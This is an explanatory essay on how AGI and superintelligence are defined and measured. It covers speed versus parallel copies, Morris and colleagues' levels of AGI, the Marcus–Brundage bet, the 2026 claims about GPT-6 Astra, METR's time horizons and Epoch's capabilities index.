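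- with the most capable models of 2026: as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers
- with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model: 1.9 billion agents, with as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye compare only the number of hours. They note that agents can also work much faster than people, and that the quality of the work varies.

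Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If that continued for a decade, computing power would be enough to run ten billion copies of every AI system running today, more than the number of people alive.

### One fast mind or a hundred copies

A mind running at 100 times human speed does 100 years of thinking in one calendar year, and 100 copies running at human speed together do the same amount. The two options can also require the same computing power. If a human-level mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, either option needs 10^17 FLOP/s.

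Copies are usually easier to provide than speed. If a language model fills a B200 chip's memory and uses all its parameters for every token, the chip needs 25 milliseconds per token to read them. This limits one copy to 40 tokens per second, about 15 times the output of a very fast typist. But each time the chip reads a parameter, it can use that parameter for many conversations at once, so extra copies add little time until the arithmetic units are fully busy.

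How much the copies achieve depends on how well the work divides. For example, a research project might take one person ten years. Eight of those years might go to reading and analysis, which a team can split up, one to a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and one to waiting for experiments that have to follow one after another.

| Who does the work | Divisible work | Chain of reasoning | Waiting for experiments | Total |
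|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 8 years | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 100 copies at human speed | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 2.08 years |
| One mind at 100 times human speed | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.09 years |
| 100 copies at 100 times human speed | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 years |

The copies can't speed up the chain of reasoning, because 99 of them would have to wait for the result of the one that is working. The fast mind finishes it sooner but still has to wait for the experiments. In the last row, ten thousand times as much thinking makes the project only about ten times as fast.

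Genewein and colleagues list the pace of the physical world among the basic limits on ASI. Cells take time to grow, and economies and the weather take time to change. A faster computer helps if it can simulate the process accurately enough to replace the experiment, but for many complex systems it can't. Building and moving things also takes time and energy. A team might run several experiments side by side, which would give the copies an advantage this example leaves out.

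*Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because the group has to divide the work and spend time communicating. It considers one exception, which is that people in a group may think more productively than one person because they bring different knowledge and methods. But a single fast mind could also try different methods one after another.

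In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) doubts that adding copies makes a group more intelligent. If all the extra computing power goes into new minds, each mind remains as limited as before. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't clear that a group keeps getting more intelligent as it grows without limit. Hutter also sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and the quality of that decision.

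Evidence from the history of science is hard to interpret. In the discussion below the reading guide, one participant used four lists of important advances and reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much, which would mean that the extra scientists added nothing to the total. He blamed poor organization, since nobody can read more than a tiny part of what others publish. Other participants replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment he did had to be much harder than the last. Both explanations fit the trend, but they have different implications for AI. A group of copies might avoid the first problem by organizing better, but that would not make the remaining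 discoveries easier.

### Running a dog's mind faster

Vinge did not think that speed alone was enough for what he called "strong superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life, but thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind first.

Nobody has run this experiment, but comparisons between species suggest the same conclusion. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, as Hutter notes, and dogs are more intelligent than worms. Brain size doesn't fully explain these differences either. According to Bostrom, a human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's.

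People who expect much from speed can reply that they start with a human-level mind, which does seem to achieve more when it has more time. Human brains have changed little over the past ten thousand years, yet people have gone from stone tools to computers by writing down what they learned and teaching it to others. A fast AI system could do the same. Vinge also gave speed a large role in human intelligence. He argued that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He expected a change as great as the one from animals to humans once computers could run such simulations much faster still.

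### Hutter's sped-up world

Hutter uses a different thought experiment to separate speed from intelligence. A computer simulates a society of minds and the world they live in. When its owner installs faster chips, everything in the simulation speeds up by the same factor. The inhabitants think faster, but their clocks, experiments and neighbours also run faster, so nothing changes for them. If they could look out at the real world, they would see it slow down. People outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. Computing power could rise a millionfold without anyone inside becoming more intelligent.

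The result depends on the simulated world speeding up too. Hutter also considers what happens when only one side changes:

- If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much it can do with the same information.
- If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. A worker whose slow colleagues suddenly start to answer at once gains in this way.

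An AI system that works in the real world is much closer to the case where only the mind speeds up, since nobody can make chemistry or human colleagues run a hundred times faster. Hutter agrees that more speed brings more intelligent decisions in that case. His thought experiment therefore shows that speed and intelligence are different, but not that speed is useless.

Whether extra speed makes a mind better at a task or only quicker depends on how far the mind is from the best possible performance. In noughts and crosses, the best strategy guarantees at least a draw, and two players who have mastered it can differ only in how quickly they move. Chess also has a perfect strategy in theory, but no computer in our universe could search every possible game to find it, so there is always room for a better player.

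### What extra time buys

Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. Hutter calls these anytime algorithms. A chess program can look further ahead if it has more time, and language models tend to do better when they can reason for longer. Extra memory also helps, because a program can store results it has already worked out.

The gain can still be small. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. A program that examines every possible line of play therefore needs 35 times as much computing power to look one move further ahead, counting each player's moves separately:

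extra moves = log(increase in computing power) / log(35)

A hundredfold increase lets the program look 1.3 moves further, and a millionfold increase 3.9. A better program skips lines that can't affect its choice. At best, this reduces the 35 moves to consider at each turn to about 6, the square root of 35, and the hundredfold increase then adds 2.6 moves. Genewein and colleagues argue that, in AI generally, brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field and breakthroughs come from better ways of deciding where to search.

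The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger version of the case for speed and memory. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that all hardware limits on human thought are limits of speed or memory, and that people can overcome both by using computers. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he compares this to how people have long used pencil and paper. If he is right, people with good computers could eventually reach any kind of understanding that better hardware could give an AI system.

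His argument relies on the fact that a person with enough time and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program. At one step per second, a person would need more than 30 million years to do what a machine running at 10^15 operations per second does in one second. Even with unlimited time, a person could carry out the steps without understanding them. Someone who knows nothing about chess could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and win without knowing why any of the moves were good.

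Bostrom introduced quality superintelligence to cover differences like the one between a dog and a person. He suggests that such differences could come from the design of a mind. Seeing takes an enormous amount of computation, but people find it easy and geometry hard because the brain has special circuits for vision. An AI system with equally specialized support for engineering or programming might do those just as easily. But quality has no unit like bytes or FLOP/s, and *Superintelligence 5* points out that it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply it by ten. People have to look at which tasks a system can do to find out whether it has quality superintelligence.

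## Defining AGI by the tasks a system can do

Most current definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, regardless of its hardware. People mainly want to know whether AI can write their software, diagnose their illnesses or do their jobs, and a list of tasks is more directly relevant to those questions than memory in bytes or speed in FLOP/s. The same list works for a language model, a simulated brain or a design nobody has invented yet. Anyone who doubts a result can run the tasks again.

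The term "AGI" originally combined the two approaches. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in nearly all industrial and military work. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues argue that a definition should cover only what a system can do. Language models have succeeded without learning the way people do, so a system probably doesn't need to resemble a brain to be as capable as a person. They also leave out consciousness, partly because scientists don't agree on how to detect it in a machine.

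Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's article. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, recounts that Shane Legg proposed the same name in 2001 for a book that a group of researchers was planning. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used it first. By then, Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel had popularized the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

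### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses "AGI" for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that employers already put a price on work. Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities people count as intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price, though they may show up indirectly in book sales or a chief executive's results. A system also has to be in use before it can earn anything. If the law forbids AI systems to practise medicine, one that diagnoses better than any doctor still produces no economic value as a doctor. Morris and colleagues would therefore count what a system can do, even if nobody uses it.

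The price of a task also changes once machines can do it. Firms and observatories used to employ people, known as computers, to do arithmetic. Machines made that work nearly worthless, so it now makes up very little of the work that counts as economically valuable. If the same happens to translation and programming, AI systems could take over one occupation after another while people still do most of the work that remains valuable.

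For several years the definition also had legal consequences. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), under the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which dates from Microsoft's first investment in 2019, AGI affected what technology Microsoft could use, for how long, and how the companies shared revenue. On 28 October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 either way, and would include models built after AGI.

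Six months later the companies dropped the link. Under their agreement of 27 April 2026, the revenue payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress, and the licence, which is no longer exclusive, runs until 2032. Because these dates are fixed, large payments no longer depend on how the panel would interpret "most" and "economically valuable".

### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a series of levels. They rate a system's performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, separately from its generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. Their examples date from 2023:

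| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
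| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

To count as general at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so in a test of English writing, a system is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. In 2023 language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

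Morris and colleagues place several rival definitions of AGI in the table. They put the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI existed in 2023 at level 1, Legg's definition at level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what a system can do but use "AGI" to mean different levels.

Probably no person would qualify as "Competent AGI", despite its modest name, because someone who is as good as the median lawyer is unlikely to be as good as the median programmer, accountant and translator as well. The bar for ASI, at the top of the scale, is lower than the one Genewein and colleagues set, since a system could meet it by beating every individual and still lose to a large group of experts.

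The table has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know the degree to forecast a system's effects. They propose five levels above zero, and rate four systems as examples:

| Level of generality | What the system can do | Example |
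|---|---|---|
| 1 | One specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| 2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | None of the four |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None of the four |

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same generality rating, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as the stronger reasoner and better at coordinating several objectives, abilities they rate on other scales. The levels of generality reflect little of how well a system does each task, so they work best alongside a measure like Morris's percentiles.

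### Ten tasks and a pass mark

A definition becomes easier to test if it names the tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet in December 2024 on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus is a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks fall into groups by difficulty:

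- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- **The most proficient people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

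A system that managed everything in the first two groups would have six successes and would still need two from the last group, which contains tasks few people could manage. A commenter on the bet objected that the prize-worthy books, screenplays and discoveries were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The consultancy Forrester makes the same objection in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

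Under the terms of the bet, developers may adapt a system to each task, much as a person studies screenplays before writing one, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges will decide the results, which may take months. The judges can check a proof mechanically, but they have to rely on taste to decide whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

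### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D scene of a city and draft a tax return. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for the company's mission. Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

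Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". In the same post he promised another 400,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

Huang had already declared once that year that AGI had been achieved. R&D World describes his standard then as an AI agent creating an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app's popularity soon fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A single commercial success would meet that standard, so the standard doesn't test whether a system's abilities are general.

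AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, between 57% and 60% on Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

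These figures are not percentiles, so a score of 57% does not mean that Astra outperforms 57% of people. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has expert-level questions from many fields, and probably no one person could answer 57% of them unaided. To give Astra a level on Morris's scale, someone would have to test skilled adults on the same tasks and measure what share of those adults Astra outperforms.

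Developers and researchers had not run many of the older tests on Astra. The AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Its list also includes tests that need a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society cites this case to warn that a single system may not have all the abilities that several systems have shown between them.

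The evidence that Astra is AGI was incomplete by OpenAI's own definition. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of tasks from paid occupations. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation, told the Australian magazine Information Age that OpenAI's definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Forrester disagreed and accused independent experts of moving the goalposts.

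More test results may not settle whether current systems are AGI, because the answer depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only on definitions based on task performance. It failed on definitions based on a psychological profile or the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and on Morris's levels. The result was unclear on economic definitions because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another researcher might score some of them differently. Some of the evidence is also out of date, such as the 24%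 score of the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition.

### Which tasks count

Nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do, so Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding new tasks. If a system fails at something people can typically do, it has not reached the level being tested. If it keeps passing new tasks, any remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter in practice. Developers also can't train a system on tasks that nobody has written yet.

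Existing benchmarks are further from this ideal. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

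An alternative to testing each task separately is to test whether a system can learn new tasks. The roboticist Murray Shanahan defined AGI in 2015 as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Morris and colleagues consider this ability essential, because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. Testing for it shortens the list of tasks but doesn't replace it, since testers still have to choose which new skills the system should learn.

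Agüera y Arcas thinks that one task may be enough. He suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader range of abilities. A model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of a text well, and people can then ask it to do almost anything they can describe. Language is a more separate ability in humans, since people who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. This may explain why they are so general, but they can still be bad at many of the tasks people give them, so Morris and colleagues insist on measuring performance as well.

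### Which people to compare with

Whether a system reaches "human level" depends on which people are in the sample, as the experts' scores on GPQA Diamond showed. Aguilera Briones adds that "better than the average human" does not specify which tasks are compared, how much effort the people make, or how much help they can get.

Morris and colleagues' rule is to compare systems only with skilled adults, but they don't always follow it. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Under their rule, an Expert system would have to beat 90% of people who can draw.

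They also leave open whether the people may use tools. They suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since the car would replace that driver. By the same reasoning, programmers being compared with an AI programmer could use AI themselves. The human baseline would then rise with every new model, and an AI system might never get far ahead of people who use AI well.

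Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such a failure would show that Astra does not match all human abilities, but Astra could still meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires only "most" economically valuable work.

### How many tasks are enough

Definitions differ on the share of tasks a system has to master. OpenAI's charter requires mastery of most economically valuable work, the Marcus–Brundage bet requires eight tasks out of ten, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level requires all human cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues hesitate to give a number, but they expect the right share to be very high and below 100%, because people who are bad at some things still count as generally intelligent.

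The number matters a great deal for a system with uneven abilities. Suppose that testers rate a system on ten tasks and get the levels 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 on Morris's scale:

| Share of tasks required | Highest level reached on that many tasks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| More than half (6 of 10) | 3 | Expert AGI |
| 80% (8 of 10) | 2 | Competent AGI |
| 90% (9 of 10) | 1 | Emerging AGI |

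The system is the same in each row. Its rating would also change if the testers split a task it does well into three, so they have to agree on what counts as one task before they can agree on a share.

A high share of tasks can still mean a low share of whole jobs. If a job consists of 20 different tasks, and a system can do 95% of all tasks, with the failures scattered at random, the chance that it can do the entire job is

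0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

In practice, failures tend to cluster, so some jobs would be easy to automate and others much harder. But a system could meet a definition of AGI based on "most tasks" and still need a person's help in most jobs.

### Whether physical tasks belong

Economically valuable work includes plumbing, surgery and cooking, so by a literal reading of OpenAI's charter, AGI may need robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. They hold that physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't required for it. Mogi's interest in embodied cognition suggests that a system may need a body to understand some cognitive tasks. If so, it will need one to pass those tasks, and the definition doesn't have to mention bodies.

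Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet because they didn't want it to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. One of Marcus's earlier lists had included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Huxiu reports that Elon Musk also limited his prediction to digital work in September 2026, when he said AI would be able to do all of it by the end of 2027.

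Limiting a definition of AGI to cognitive tasks makes testing easier, but a system without a body could then meet the definition while people still did all the building, nursing and cleaning. Anyone using the definition to predict effects on employment also has to account for physical work.

### All tasks and all occupations

A small change in a question's wording can greatly change what experts predict. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

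| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (1,714 respondents) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (774 respondents) | 2037 | 2116 |

The date by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task is 69 years from the equivalent date for every occupation, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations consist of tasks. The arithmetic of 20-task jobs can't explain the gap, because it applies only when machines still fail at some tasks.

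Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

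Physical work is probably only part of the explanation. Survey respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs received the most answers, 91, followed by the sciences with 77. These are mostly desk jobs, and AI researchers may have been reluctant to predict that their own profession would be automated early.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. The 50% date for every task was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues gave respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they gave fixed years and asked for probabilities. The dates in the table combine both methods.

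The survey also asked about single tasks. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050, 27 years after the survey. Three years after the survey, OpenAI announced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

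## Putting many tasks on one scale

A system tested on a hundred tasks has a hundred results, but most people want one number. A plain average depends heavily on which tasks are in the test, and it is of little use once models pass nearly all of them. Researchers use two other methods, ranking tasks by how long they take people and working out how hard each benchmark is from the scores of many AI models.

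### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long human experts need to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR begins by timing people, whom its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system and work as fast as they can. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original paper, adds that METR paid extra for speed or success. People failed if they gave up, answered incorrectly or ran out of time after eight hours.

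METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2). The original paper used 170 tasks and more than 800 human attempts. The tasks came from HCAST, a set of software tasks, from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and from 66 shorter tasks that METR wrote. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks.

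Each model then attempts every task six times, inside a harness that lets it run code and use other tools. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

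Huxiu gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to work out the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × ln(h / t)

At 80% success, P / (1 − P) is 4, so with times in minutes

β = ln 4 / ln(720 / 70) = 1.386 / 2.331 ≈ 0.595

At 95% success, P / (1 − P) is 19, and the length of task is

t = 720 / 19^(1 / 0.595) ≈ 5 minutes

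| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19 seconds |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 33% | 40 hours |
| 20% | 120 hours |

An employer who can check the work and throw away failures might care about the 12 hours, while one who needs the work to be right almost every time would care about the five minutes.

The top rows are only an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful in this range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. If so, Astra's success rate on five-minute tasks may be little better than on half-hour ones.

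At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Human working time

METR explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is often mistaken for how long an AI system can work without help, which is how Huxiu describes its figures for Astra. If the same model ran on chips twice as fast, it would finish sooner but its horizon would stay the same, provided it already had enough time.

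Extra copies don't lengthen the horizon much either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault. Speed and copying alone therefore don't give a system a long horizon.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling roughly every seven months.

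Growth has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which means it grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow from a work week of 40 hours to a work year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

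A work week is more than three times Huxiu's 12-hour figure. The difference may come from the tasks. METR had warned that its earlier suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the November suite includes much longer tasks.

### AGI for a given length of time

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had already used human time to define AGI in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have a time t to do the task. His examples include:

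| Time | Tasks |
|---|---|
| One second | Recognizing objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| One hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients |
| One day | Writing an insightful essay, negotiating a business deal |
| One month | Founding a company, writing a large piece of software |

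Ngo expected a one-year AGI to beat people at almost everything, because most longer projects consist of parts that take less than a year. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

Under this definition, the question is how large t is, not whether AGI has arrived. Unlike this definition, the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues, which compare systems with increasingly high percentiles of skilled people, do not fix how long those people work.

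METR's horizon is the closest thing to a measurement of t, but the two are not interchangeable. A t-AGI has to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, while the models METR tests only have to succeed half the time, mainly on software tasks. METR found that horizons in other fields grow at similar exponential rates but differ in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a one-week horizon in software would not be a one-week AGI if its horizon in other fields were only a few minutes.

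Ngo also extended the idea to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats most groups of n experts who work together for a time t. If t is one year, the system has to beat individual experts when n is one, large research organizations when n is a thousand, and all of humanity when n is eight billion. The thousand-expert level is close to what Genewein and colleagues mean by ASI.

Separate values for t and n are useful because extra people, like extra copies of an AI system, speed up only the work that can be divided. A system might match a large group at reading a library but do worse than a single expert at a year of consecutive experiments.

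### Joining benchmarks

The other method does not need human timings. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine the results of many benchmarks even though no model has taken all of them. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

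Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 1, and Easy has a difficulty of 0. Old and New are two models that have never taken the same benchmark, but a third model, Middle, has taken both:

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Old scores 50% on Easy, so its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 0. Middle's 88% on Easy gives it an ability of 2. Middle scores 27% on Hard, so Hard's difficulty is one unit above Middle's ability, at 3. New scores 73% on Hard, so its ability is one unit above Hard's difficulty, at 4. The formula then predicts the missing scores, about 5% for Old on Hard and 98% for New on Easy. With real data the slopes are unknown too, so researchers need many more models tested on the same benchmarks.

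Only the differences between abilities affect the scores, so Epoch can choose where the scale starts and how large a unit is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166. This means only that Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, a gap four-fifths as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The number is not an IQ, although it looks like one.

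METR's curve has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. That makes the ECI much easier to extend, since Epoch can add any published benchmark. But the index has no human reference point, so an ECI of 166 can't show whether Astra is above or below human level.

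### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks whose results a program can check, and few jobs are like that. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Code that passes every test can also be too badly organized to use, and the agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

The people whom METR times also start without any background on the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who needs longer than someone already familiar with the project. A model with an eight-hour horizon can therefore do less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

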